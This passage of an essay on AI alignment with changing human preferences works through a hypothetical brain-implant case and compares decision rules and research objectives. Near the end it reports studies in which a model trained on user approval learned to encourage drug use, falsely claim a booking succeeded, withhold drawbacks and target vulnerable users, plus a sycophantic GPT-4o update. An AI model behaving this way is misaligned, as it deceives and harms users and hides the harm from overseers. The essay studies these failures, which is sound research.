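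Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice. In their example of a system that recommends content, they had to choose what it would show by default, and they call their choice "somewhat arbitrary".

The problem is worse if the change is permanent. If removing the implant could never restore Marta's old wants, then by the time the AI arrived she could no longer return to her unconnected state of mind. The test would exclude the preferences she had then, so whoever connected her would have removed her unconnected self's veto. The designers could still include those preferences, since the test can cover states of mind that a person can't reach, but they would have to decide that this particular lost self deserved a veto.

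One could also compare every policy with the life Marta would have had if nobody had connected her. But choosing this baseline means treating the connection as interference to be undone, which Marta would dispute once she was connected.

### Weighing the selves

The AI could let a large gain for one self outweigh a smaller loss for another, instead of giving each self a veto. Pettigrew (2018) develops a theory of this kind in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. He had spent years deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change his values. He proposes treating a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and choosing as one might on behalf of a group.

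In slightly simplified form, the value of an act a is

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · Σ αᵢ · Uᵢ(a, s).

The outer sum is over the possible outcomes s, each weighted by the probability the person now assigns to it. The inner sum is over the selves she has in s. Uᵢ is the utility function of self i, αᵢ is that self's weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Pettigrew averages the utilities but uses only the person's present probabilities. When one person chooses for a group, the members can reasonably object if she considers only her own values, but not if she relies on her own well-informed beliefs about the facts, because they all want those beliefs to be accurate.

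Take two of Marta's selves, the present one and a later one, and let α be the weight of the present one. If the AI leaves her alone, both selves are unconnected and the value is 10. If it connects her, the value is

α × (−100) + (1 − α) × 100 = 100 − 200α.

With equal weights this is 0, so the AI leaves her alone. If her present self has a weight of 0.4, it is 20, and the AI connects her. The AI's choice changes at a weight of 0.45. The AI considers only her present preferences at α = 1 and only her later ones at α = 0.

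This rule gives connected Marta no say over the life in which she never exists. If she had a say, equal weights would give leaving Marta alone a score of (10 − 100)/2 = −45 and connecting her a score of 0, so the AI would connect her.

Pettigrew's theory is about people choosing for themselves, but he has also applied it to nudges, where somebody else influences the choice. People often judge a nudge legitimate if the person nudged approves of it afterwards. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein objected that a nudge can pass this test merely by changing the person's values, as the implant would. In the alternative test that Pettigrew's theory offers, the person's later approval is only part of a weighted total. Somebody still has to choose the weights, and if Marta's AI chose them, it would in effect be choosing whether to connect her.

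The answer can also depend on how much detail the AI uses to describe the options. Pettigrew gives the example of a prospective parent who will come to value having whichever kind of child, introverted or extroverted, the evidence suggests they have. If the description mentions only becoming a parent, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If it distinguishes introverts from extroverts, adopting scores 0 and the recommendation reverses. Pettigrew's solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail that adding more would not change any self's utility. Marta's AI would therefore have to specify both how her pupils progress and how the current feels, because each matters to at least one of her selves.

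### Letting each self judge only its own life

Bykvist also counts the preferences of every possible self, but only those about the life that self leads. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), he considers someone who would prefer being single if they married and would prefer being married if they stayed single. He concludes that what you prudentially ought to do doesn't depend on how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it. He thinks we should instead compare how much the married person would favour married life with how much the single person would favour single life.

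Marta's present horror at being connected then gets no weight. Unconnected Marta rates her own life at 10 and connected Marta rates hers at 100, so connection counts as better for her.

Bykvist's rule can override a preference that both selves share. Suppose unconnected Marta scores teaching at 5 and connection at 0, while a cheerful connected Marta scores teaching at 25 and connection at 20. Both prefer teaching. But the rule compares the score each Marta gives the life she actually leads, which is 5 for teaching and 20 for connection, so it favours connection. Carroll and colleagues use these four numbers to show that an AI can act against a unanimous preference if it scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment.

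Bykvist accepts this consequence because he thinks the alternative is worse. Suppose that if a woman remained depressed, she would detest every life she could lead and score each at −20, and if she were treated, she would love every one and score each at 20. Both versions of her are indifferent between the depressed life and the treated one. It would be absurd to conclude that the two lives are equally good for her, so preferences between lives can't be all that matters. This is a strong argument for treating depression. It also supports connecting Marta if her high scores reflect a better life, but not if she would just be scoring more generously.

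He assumes that irrational and inauthentic attitudes have already been excluded, and a craving produced by an implant might be among them. He also assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life. He says that he has not dealt with conflicts over time or the creation of new desires, both of which will occur in Marta's life if the AI connects her.

### How strongly does each self care?

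Pettigrew's and Bykvist's rules both require the AI to compare how strongly different selves hold their preferences, but a utility function has no natural unit. If we multiply all of connected Marta's scores by 2, they still describe someone who prefers the implant and would take the same gambles to keep it. But the equally weighted value of connecting her rises from 0 to (−100 + 200)/2 = 50, which is more than the 10 for leaving her alone. Any multiplier above 1.2 makes connecting her score higher than leaving her alone.

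Adding a constant can change the result too. If we add 30 to all of connected Marta's scores, Pettigrew's average for connecting her becomes (−100 + 130)/2 = 15, which is again higher than the 10 for leaving her alone. The 10 doesn't change, because connected Marta doesn't exist in that life.

Her behaviour won't tell the AI which unit is right. The usual choice rule depends only on β · r, her reliability multiplied by the reward. If we multiply every reward by c and divide β by c, we get

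(β/c) × (c · r) = β · r,

so the rule predicts exactly the same choices. Connected Marta might care twice as much about the implant as the AI assumed, or care the same amount and choose twice as reliably. The AI could settle this by assuming that β is the same before and after connection, but an implant that takes over her attention could easily change it.

The AI might ask the earlier and later Marta how much each cares, but each has a reason to exaggerate. Carroll and colleagues point out that if one self could adjust its scores in response to the other's, it would raise them until it won. The other would do the same, so the scores would keep rising.

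Bykvist replies to doubts about such comparisons by pointing out that people make them all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He adds that his rule would still give some guidance without them, because a life the person would favour is better than one she would dislike. This doesn't help with Marta, since each of her selves favours its own life.

Another option is to put every self's preferences on a standard scale. Pettigrew discusses several ways to do this, including a zero-one rule, which sets each self's worst option at 0 and best option at 1. If the selves are weighted equally, leaving Marta alone then scores 1 and connecting her scores 0.5. The drawback is that a mild preference counts as much as a desperate one.

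A cautious designer might try to avoid weighing the selves by having the AI take the lower of the two selves' scores for each option, then choose the option where that score is highest. But this also requires a common scale. With the original numbers, leaving Marta alone and connecting her both have a lower score of −100, so they tie. If we double the scores given by the connected Marta, the lower score for leaving her alone drops to −200, and the AI connects her.

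| Rule | Connected Marta's scores × 0.05 | Original scores | Connected Marta's scores × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selves must approve | Leave her alone | Leave her alone | Leave her alone |
| Pettigrew's average, equal weights | Leave her alone | Leave her alone | Connect her |
| Bykvist's comparison | Leave her alone | Connect her | Connect her |
| The more pessimistic score | Leave her alone | Tie | Connect her |

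The veto gives the same answer in every column because it compares each self's scores only with that self's other scores. The pessimistic rule can do the same if it measures each self's gain or loss relative to the AI doing nothing. Connecting Marta is then a loss of 110 for her unconnected self, while doing nothing is a loss for neither self, so the AI leaves her alone whatever unit we choose for her connected self. But in this form the rule only allows actions that pass the test of unambiguous desirability, so it becomes another version of the veto. One objecting self can still block any benefit, and if Marta is already connected, the result still depends on the battery.

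## Does it matter how the later preference came about?

Rules that weigh Marta's earlier and later preferences against each other use only the scores each self gives to each option, so they don't account for what caused her to change her mind. If she came to want the implant after thinking it over, her new preference would seem to deserve more weight than if a device had produced it by acting on her brain.

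### The same numbers in different stories

Carroll and colleagues give a formal reason to consider how a preference came about. In their dynamic-reward model, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and an AI trainer can nudge Diana off the couch. The two cases have the same states, actions and scores, and Marta's scores match theirs. If the AI ought to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, any rule that uses only the numbers will be wrong about one of them, because it must treat Bob and Diana alike.

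A designer could reply that the model is incomplete and should include whatever makes Diana's case different. Carroll and colleagues accept that more information might separate the cases, but they doubt that designers could represent everything relevant or get people to express it as rewards. Picking a suitable rule for Bob alone is easy, but a social media system influences its users' hobbies, travel plans and politics all at once and would need one rule for all of them. Some rule could still be right, but it would need to use more information than the scores, and the cause of a preference is an obvious candidate.

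Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) that people's values are malleable and that only some changes to them are legitimate. An AI can therefore fail by causing an illegitimate change or by preventing a legitimate one, as in lock-in.

A test of legitimacy should at least handle familiar cases. Ravi, an adult pupil of Marta's, finds Bach dull, practises for a year and comes to love him. Elena is severely depressed and sees no point in anything, including treatment, but after treatment she enjoys her life and is glad she was treated. Most people would count Ravi's and Elena's later preferences but discount the preference Marta has once she is connected. A hedonist would dispute the verdict on Marta, so a test that gives all three verdicts matches common opinion but doesn't prove that common opinion is correct.

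### Evidence and reasoning

The strictest test counts a later preference only if it came from new evidence or better reasoning. Wei Dai treats both as acceptable in a list of ways that wants change. The test works well for the implant. Marta may learn something from the current, but any desire the device produces directly comes from neither evidence nor reasoning, so the AI should ignore that desire if it can distinguish it from her others.

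The test gives the wrong answer for Elena, because if a drug lifts her mood and she starts wanting to see her friends again, she may not have discovered anything or followed an argument. One could say that depression had distorted her reasoning and the drug removed the distortion. But an advocate of wireheading could say the same about Marta's attachment to hard work.

Ravi is a borderline case. Practice teaches him to hear how the voices in a fugue fit together, which is evidence about the music, but he may also have just got used to the music. Many ordinary preferences form in this mixed way. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A strict version of the test would discard those preferences. The strict version works better when a preference clearly rests on a false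 belief. The same paper mentions students whose preferences about their education changed when researchers corrected their folk theories.

### Manipulation

Perhaps a preference shouldn't count if somebody else engineered it. To apply this to an AI, we need an account of manipulation that doesn't require knowing what the AI is thinking. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, base theirs on incentives. An AI has an incentive to control a person's preferences if changing them is one way its actions can raise its score. If it has that incentive and does change them, they treat the change as intentional. On this account, an AI that connected Marta because she would then give it better ratings would have changed her preferences on purpose.

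But Marta could come to crave the implant without being manipulated. Suppose a surgeon fits it to treat a tremor, and it unexpectedly produces bliss and a craving for more. Her craving is no better a guide to her good than if an AI had planned it, yet a test that rejects only preferences produced by manipulation would accept it.

If every deliberate influence counts as manipulation, the test also excludes too much. Elena's therapist intends to change what she wants, and Ravi's teacher may start with the catchiest prelude to get him hooked. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence can be the main benefit of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. We could narrow the definition to influence that is hidden, or to influence that works against the person's interests. But the first definition would allow an AI to connect Marta openly, and the second would require the AI to know already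 what her interests are.

### Consent in advance

Another test counts a later preference only if the person agreed beforehand to the change that produced it. Marta refused, so her craving doesn't count. But Elena also refused, because her depression had convinced her that nothing would help, so the test wrongly excludes the preference she has after recovering. *Constructive Alignment* notes that bioethicists distinguish autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness. That distinction could justify counting Elena's later preference, but only after someone had judged that her refusal came from her illness.

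Requiring consent doesn't rule out wireheading, because a man could knowingly ask for an implant that will make him crave stimulation he doesn't enjoy. His consent may be a reason to let him have it, but it doesn't make his later craving evidence that the implant is good for him.

People can also give instructions about their future requests. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should follow her earlier instructions or her later one.

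Suppose Marta agrees to a month's connection on the condition that the AI disconnects her at the end, whatever she says. On the last day she begs it not to. Disconnecting her seems right, because she foresaw the begging and gave the instruction for that reason. Alice's instruction has the same form, but the implant caused Marta's change of mind, whereas Alice may simply have reconsidered how much her health matters to her, and it would be wrong for an assistant to refuse her fast food for the rest of her life. An AI that follows advance instructions therefore still needs a way to tell legitimate changes of mind from illegitimate ones.

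### Wishes about one's own wishes

Someone who wishes she didn't want cigarettes already discounts her own craving. Matija Franklin, Hal Ashton and colleagues, who study how AI systems change and manipulate preferences, call such wishes meta-preferences. Before she is connected to the implant, Marta doesn't want to crave it, so her later craving doesn't count. If Ravi wishes he could enjoy Bach, his later enjoyment does count. Elena is again the hard case, because she may think she deserves to be miserable and have no wish to recover.

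The AI could instead ask after the change. Elena would then endorse her recovery, but Marta, once connected, might endorse her craving. Carroll and colleagues report a partial answer from the economist David George. He thought that most changes affect what people want but not what they wish they wanted, and that we can still assess a person's welfare if both change, as long as they don't change in step. By this standard, we could assess Marta's welfare if the device left her ashamed of her craving, but not if it also made her proud of it. So an AI that asks afterwards is most likely to approve the devices that change a person most thoroughly.

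The dynamic-reward model can't directly express such wishes, because its reward functions score only actions and states of the world. Carroll and colleagues suggest that it might be useful to let them also score changes from one reward function to another. Marta could then give a low score to the change in her desires, however pleasant her life was afterwards.

### Can the person go back?

If removing the implant would restore Marta's old wants, the change is reversible, so a simple reversibility test would let her craving count, even though she would never choose to go back. Requiring that she be able to bring herself to go back would exclude the craving, but it would be too strict for the other cases. Ravi can stop listening to Bach, but he probably can't return to hearing him as he did before. Elena's recovery would be no more legitimate if she could easily become depressed again. Being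 able to undo a change limits the damage if the change was a mistake, but gives little indication of whether it was one.

Ammann proposes judging a change by how much self-determination it involved. Ravi chose his lessons and could have stopped in any week. If the AI connects Marta against her will, she has no part in directing the change. Elena's recovery does badly on this measure if doctors treat her without her consent, unless we also consider whether the change leaves a person better able to direct her own life. Recovery makes Elena better able to do so, while an implant that Marta can't bring herself to switch off makes her less able.

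With that addition, self-determination is the only test that gives the expected answer in all three cases. But it would also count against having a child, which leaves people less free to change course. It also assumes that directing one's own life matters more than being content, so it won't persuade someone who would gladly give up some control over their life to be more content.

### Using the preferences that would have developed anyway

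Some technical proposals avoid defining legitimacy by comparing what happens with what would have happened without the AI. Carroll and colleagues describe an objective in which the AI maximises

Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

Here P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) is the probability that the person would have had reward function θ at time t if the AI had done nothing. The AI judges each moment by the preferences the person would probably have had by then if left alone.

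Without the AI, Marta would have stayed unconnected. The AI therefore scores every week by the preferences she has when unconnected, which give 10 to leaving her alone and −100 to connecting her, so it leaves her alone. Unlike an AI that keeps to her first preferences, it also follows changes that would have happened without it. For example, if she would have tired of teaching at sixty, it stops finding her pupils then.

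But what would have happened anyway may be nothing to admire. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that, by the spring, a persuasive salesman would have given Marta the same preferences as her connected self. In a spring week, leaving her alone scores

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34,

and connecting her scores

0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = −20.

The AI connects her even if the salesman never calls, because the formula uses the probability that she would have changed her mind, not whether she did. It switches to connecting her once that probability exceeds about 35 per cent.

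Elena's case shows how this objective can prevent improvement. Suppose that while depressed she scores a week of treatment at −5, that after recovering she would score it at 20, and that she always scores a week without treatment at 0 (these numbers are invented). If q is the probability that she would have recovered by a given week without help, treatment in that week scores

−5 × (1 − q) + 20q = 25q − 5.

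The AI treats her only in weeks when q is above 20 per cent. If she has little chance of recovering by herself, it never treats her.

This objective doesn't remove every incentive to influence people either. Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life. He would keep his ambition if left alone, so the AI still pushes him into poetry.

### Forbidding any influence

A stricter objective from Carroll and colleagues lets the AI serve whatever the person wants at each moment, but only through policies that satisfy

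P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop),

where H is the number of time steps. Every possible history of the person's preferences must be exactly as likely under the AI's policy π as it would be if the AI did nothing.

This rules out connecting Marta. It still allows the mild treatment, which lifts her mood without changing what she wants. But the AI is not allowed to help Ravi enjoy Bach or to treat Elena's depression, even if they ask, unless their preferences would have changed in the same way without its help. If the model counts beliefs as part of a person's state of mind, the AI is not even allowed to correct a false belief. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, doing nothing is the only policy this objective recommends.

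### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues propose a less restrictive approach. They call a part of the world delicate if writing a reward for it is hard and deliberately changing it can easily do harm. A person's preferences are a typical example. Their AI may affect delicate things, but it gets no reward for the results.

To score a possible action, the AI first predicts how Marta's preferences would develop if it took a default action, such as doing nothing. It then predicts what else would follow from the action it is considering, while holding her preferences to the first prediction. Apart from a constant, the score is

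U(a, Z_ā),

where a is the action under consideration, ā is the default action and Z_ā is the course her preferences would take after the default. The name comes from diagrams of cause and effect. Connecting Marta could raise the AI's score along a path that runs through her changed preferences, and the objective removes that path from the calculation. The AI therefore judges the connection by the preferences she would have kept, and leaves her alone.

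The AI may still change Marta's preferences as a side effect. It could buy her tickets to a concert she already wants to hear, even if the evening gave her a lasting taste for opera. But it couldn't count that new taste as a reason to buy them.

This is safe only if side effects on her preferences are unlikely to be harmful, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens if you press the right spots but survives being fumbled with or even used as a mallet. They suggest that people's political beliefs might be fairly stable. Carroll and colleagues think many real settings are not stable, and cite the simulated recommender system in Farquhar and colleagues' paper as an example.

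Preferences are unlikely to remain stable under brain stimulation, because it can create a craving that nobody intended, as it did in the woman with the thalamic electrode. An AI with a path-specific objective would decide whether to recommend that electrode as if the electrode would not change her preferences. The AI would therefore have no incentive to make her crave the current, but it would also ignore the craving and its consequences.

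The objective is also difficult to apply in practice. Beyond a single time step, according to Farquhar and colleagues, experiments cannot identify the path-specific effects it requires. Nobody can observe a Marta who is connected but whose preferences don't respond, so designers would have to rely on a causal model of her.

### What counts as doing nothing?

All these objectives need a baseline, and there are several possible ones. Carroll and colleagues note that studies of social media have compared recommendation systems with chronological feeds, other recommendation systems, random recommendations and no platform. For an AI that has run Marta's diary for years, doing nothing could mean sending no message today, switching itself off for good or never having existed.

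The objectives also start their comparisons at different times. The natural-preferences objective uses what Marta would have wanted if the AI had done nothing from the beginning, while the path-specific objective makes a new comparison at each decision. The table assumes that an implant keeps running unless someone removes it, and that the default action is to do nothing.

| Situation | Natural preferences | No influence allowed | Path-specific objective |
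|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger is about to connect Marta by force, and the AI could stop him | Lets him | Must let him | Lets him |
| The AI connected her by accident last month | Disconnects her | Gives no guidance, because the AI has already broken the constraint | Keeps her connected |
| Elena would stay depressed without help | Withholds treatment | Must withhold treatment | Withholds treatment |

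The AI lets the stranger go ahead because Marta would come to want the implant if it did nothing. Leaving the stranger out of that baseline would again mean judging his influence illegitimate.

If the AI goes by what Marta would have wanted had it never helped her, it can correct an accident it caused, but it will also disregard later changes in her preferences that its help led to. Suppose it finds her a sculpture class and she gradually gives up the piano for sculpture. Twenty years later, the AI would still be filling her week with piano pupils.

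### Governing how preferences form

*Constructive Alignment* starts from the view that AI systems will influence people's preferences whatever their designers do, so designers should govern that influence. The AI pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints. It may move her preferences only so far from a baseline. It must not create too much conflict between her immediate wants, goals, identity and values. Looking back at the end, she must broadly endorse what happened. Her factual beliefs must not become less accurate. And when the AI is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

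Suppose Marta reads an honest account of the implant, changes her mind and asks for a permanent connection. Neither the constraint on beliefs nor the one on endorsement gives the AI a reason to refuse, because her beliefs are accurate and the AI would test endorsement against her final preferences, when she would already be connected and glad of it. An implant that changed only her urges might fail the constraint on conflict, because it would set them against her values, but one that also changed her values to match would pass.

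The AI would probably still refuse, because her consent doesn't bring the shift in her preferences under the cap. The requirement to keep her options open would be another reason to refuse if the AI doubted that her new wish would last.

The cap limits the total shift, which is the sum of the gaps from the baseline at every step, so oddly a small lasting change can count for more than a large brief one. Suppose the connection opens a gap of 2 on some scale and Ravi's love of Bach opens a gap of 0.1. If the gap is counted weekly, a fortnight's connection adds 4 to the total, while ten years of enjoying Bach adds 52. A total budget of 50 would therefore rule out Bach but allow the connection, unless the separate limit on each week's gap ruled it out.

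The choice of baseline can remove this problem. For education, the paper suggests comparing the AI with a human tutor, who might also have led Ravi to love Bach. But if designers compared Marta's AI with a clinic that connects anyone who asks, the cap would allow her connection too. The paper concedes that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction, where an AI may have to intervene to preserve someone's agency, and that designers must also commit to a view of which changes are improvements. Designers who use the framework therefore have to supply their own standard of value and state it openly.

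### Norms for the AI's job

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, proposes aligning AI assistants with negotiated standards for what a good assistant should do, instead of trying to determine which preference has authority. A system with a narrower role would follow the norms of its task.

The response to Marta's request would then depend on which AI she asked. A piano-teaching program would decline, because fitting implants is not its job. A medical system might check that she understood the offer, look for signs of depression and insist on a timed trial. A general assistant might give her accurate information and help her find a doctor without pressing her either way. These are guesses about the norms people would agree on, and a society that valued pleasure more might choose others.

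People who disagree about hedonism could still agree to require a waiting period or an independent assessment, much as people with different values accept common rules for surgery. Such rules could also address how a preference arose, for instance by forbidding an assistant to treat a craving it had created as permission to continue. The AI would then not need to choose a standard of value for itself.

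The people negotiating its norms would still have to make that choice when deciding whether Elena's doctors may override her refusal and whether Marta may bind herself to a disconnection she will later resist. They would also have to decide who takes part. People who already have implants have a stake, but if they all want implants to be easier to get, each new recipient adds support for looser rules. A company that sold implants could then loosen the norms by selling more of them.

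## What do real trials show about preferences before and after an experience?

Marta's implant doesn't exist, so researchers can't ask people about it before and after they use it. But they have measured milder changes, such as how much people value Facebook after a month without it, or whether they want an AI companion after a month of talking to one. Unlike wireheading, these experiences don't stimulate the brain directly, but they too can affect the answer a person gives afterwards.

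A trial of this kind may find a change in what people want, what they do, or only the ratings they give. These can differ, since someone may open an app every hour and wish they didn't, or give a chatbot a high score because it has just praised them.

### Four weeks without Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment in which some Facebook users deactivated their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These users spent less time online and more on other activities, such as watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported greater well-being.

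After the experiment, the people who had deactivated Facebook used it much less, and the reduction persisted. They also put a lower value on it, which economists usually measure by the payment a person would demand to stay off for a set period. Their preferences had therefore changed along with their behaviour. Allcott and colleagues infer that the usual measures may overstate how much users benefit from Facebook. An AI that learned only from what people demanded at the start could overstate the benefit too.

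The experiment is roughly the reverse of Marta's case, because the users already had the thing in question and tried living without it. After four weeks away, they had experienced both options, as Mill requires of a judge. That is a good reason to treat their later valuation as closer to an informed preference.

But a month away from Facebook may weaken people's habit of using it as well as inform them. Suppose a user demands $100 to stay off Facebook if asked before the break and $85 if asked after it (the figures are invented). The $15 drop could come from learning that she enjoys her evenings more without Facebook, from losing the urge to check her phone, or from both.

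Two further measurements would help separate these explanations. Researchers could ask her again after she had been back on Facebook for several months. If her price had fallen because she learned something, it should stay low, but if it had fallen because the habit weakened, it should rise as the habit returned. Researchers could also tell other users accurately how people found the month away, without having them take the break. If those users lowered their price just as much, information alone could explain the change.

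The length of the break may matter too. In a 2017 field experiment with more than 1,700 people, users valued Facebook more after a week without it. This could mean that they had missed useful information or that Facebook is addictive. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the extra three weeks may not explain their opposite results. Still, a person who has just given something up may be a poor judge of it, even though she has recently lived both with and without it.

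*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) reports a later pair of experiments, in which users deactivated either Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. The control groups deactivated for only the first week. Mood was measured on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. Six weeks off Facebook improved it by 0.060 standard deviations, and six weeks off Instagram by 0.041. As the magazine Reason (2025) pointed out, the researchers themselves say the Instagram result is not statistically significant once they allow for the number of tests they ran.

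Even the Facebook effect is small and would move a typical person only from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. It supports the earlier finding that people feel slightly better without Facebook, but a change in how people rated their feelings doesn't show that they wanted Facebook any less.

None of these experiments can show what to do about an alteration like Marta's. A heavy Facebook user may have a strong habit, but she can take a month off, compare life with and without it, and decide to use it less. Marta's implant would make her resist the break, and it would also affect the desires she used to make the comparison.

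### The same kidney, a few days later

People also change their answers without being given a new experience. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and drinks per day before diagnosis.

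Participants could complete up to five sessions over about two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the features and the patients so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They did so less often when nearly all the features favoured one patient than when some favoured each.

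These reversals need not mean that anyone's preferences changed. In the choice rule common in value learning, a person whose preferences never change still picks the option she likes less with probability

1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)),

where Δ is the difference in value between the two options and β is her reliability. With β = 1, a constant difference of 2.8 gives the unusual answer about 6 per cent of the time, and a difference of 1.4 gives it about 20 per cent of the time. Ordinary inconsistency could therefore produce the whole range.

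Keswani and colleagues argue that the reversals are not just random noise, because people reversed themselves more often on pairs they found difficult and when they considered more features. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, since under the choice rule noise alone would produce it. When two options are nearly equal in value, Δ is small and even a person with stable preferences will often switch.

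Their better evidence comes from fitting a simple statistical model to each participant's answers in each session, then checking how often the models from different sessions agreed. The models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Random slips alone would have made the models disagree, but the disagreement would not have grown with the time between sessions. The result therefore suggests that some participants were changing how they decided.

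The researchers could not establish whether these changes were improvements. In the two groups with the steadier answers, 196 people in all, participants tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. If they were getting tired and ignoring details, an AI should probably follow their earlier, more careful judgements. If they were working out what really mattered to them, it should follow the later ones, but their choices could look the same in both cases. Another 153 people were inconsistent both in their answers and in the weight they gave each feature, perhaps because they had not yet formed a settled view or because they were answering carelessly.

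The instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on each participant's own choices, and its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable people than for the 147 most stable. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's choices together. They also trained models on a single session and tested them on later ones. For the least stable group, errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of four comparisons, and the fourth narrowly missed statistical significance.

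So an AI that learns someone's moral preferences once may get steadily worse at predicting her choices. But her later choices aren't necessarily a better guide to what she values, because the error rate counts any disagreement with a later choice as the AI's mistake, even if she was tired when she chose.

In the study, people's answers changed, and probably some of their preferences did too. Giving recent choices more weight is a suitable remedy when a person has reconsidered, while methods that tolerate noisy answers suit a person who answered by mistake.

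Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. That should help with the kidney decisions. It would help less with Marta, because the implant changed what she wanted, and she might sincerely give reasons for keeping it that she would have rejected beforehand. The kidney study also covered only a couple of weeks and used hypothetical decisions by laypeople, so it may understate how much people's moral views shift over years, or may not reflect how steady doctors would be.

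### Training a model on users' approval

An AI that learns from its users' approval gains when it can influence that approval, whereas nobody in the kidney study gained anything when a participant changed an answer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, and had other language models play its users. After each round of conversations, they trained it to produce more of what had received a thumbs-up and less of what had received a thumbs-down.

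Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when the simulated user wanted encouragement. It also learned to respond to a failed booking tool by claiming it had booked the ticket, or by suggesting that the trip was a bad idea.

One of their settings is structured much like Marta's case. A simulated user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and asks the model for advice. If the user goes ahead, they enjoy the experience, and their improved mood leads them to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead and so raised its ratings.

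Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic, and its simulated users enjoyed the experience only because the researchers designed them to. The experiment shows that these users' behaviour and ratings changed, and that ordinary training can find such a strategy if the ratings reward it. It doesn't show that trying a cigarette makes anyone think better of a chatbot, or that any real person's preferences changed.

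In another version of the therapy conversations, only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from hints in their background and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Some invented numbers show why this is hard to notice. Suppose that honest advice earns approval 70 per cent of the time from everybody, and that harmful encouragement earns it 90 per cent of the time from the vulnerable users and 10 per cent of the time from the rest. Encouraging everyone would reduce average approval to

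0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.116,

but encouraging only the vulnerable users would give

0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.7 = 0.704,

which is slightly better than the 0.700 for honest advice. A developer who watched only the average would see almost no change.

The attempted remedies worked only partly. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training helped the model do better on safety tests, but it went on doing much of the harm. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data reduced the harm further, though in some cases the model learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

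### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, real users encountered a milder version of this problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

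The update combined several changes, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another reward signal in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. This is the company's account of its own mistake, and it does not show how much the ratings contributed.

The small number of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later said this had been "the wrong call".

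In this episode, ratings favoured a worse model, but that is not evidence that the model changed what its users wanted. People may always have enjoyed praise, and the training made the model better at supplying it. As in wireheading, a system can win approval by producing a pleasant feeling instead of doing what the approval was meant to reward. But unlike Marta, who would report that everything was fine once connected, the users could still object. Their feedback was among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it decided within days that something was wrong.

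In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That remedy is sensible if people tire of flattery, but it would not protect Marta, who would be just as satisfied with the implant after ten years as on the first day.

### A month of talking to a chatbot

A British chatbot trial most closely matches the before-and-after question, because it measured liking and wanting separately. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

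The researchers varied how much the chatbot sought a relationship with the user. At one extreme, it joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user. At the other, it was cold and formal. To control this precisely, they found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with relationship-seeking and added or subtracted it in measured amounts, from −1 to +1. They randomly assigned people to one of the five resulting versions, to conversations about either personal matters or British politics, and to a chatbot that either remembered earlier conversations or did not.

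The table compares the versions that sought a relationship with those that avoided one. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

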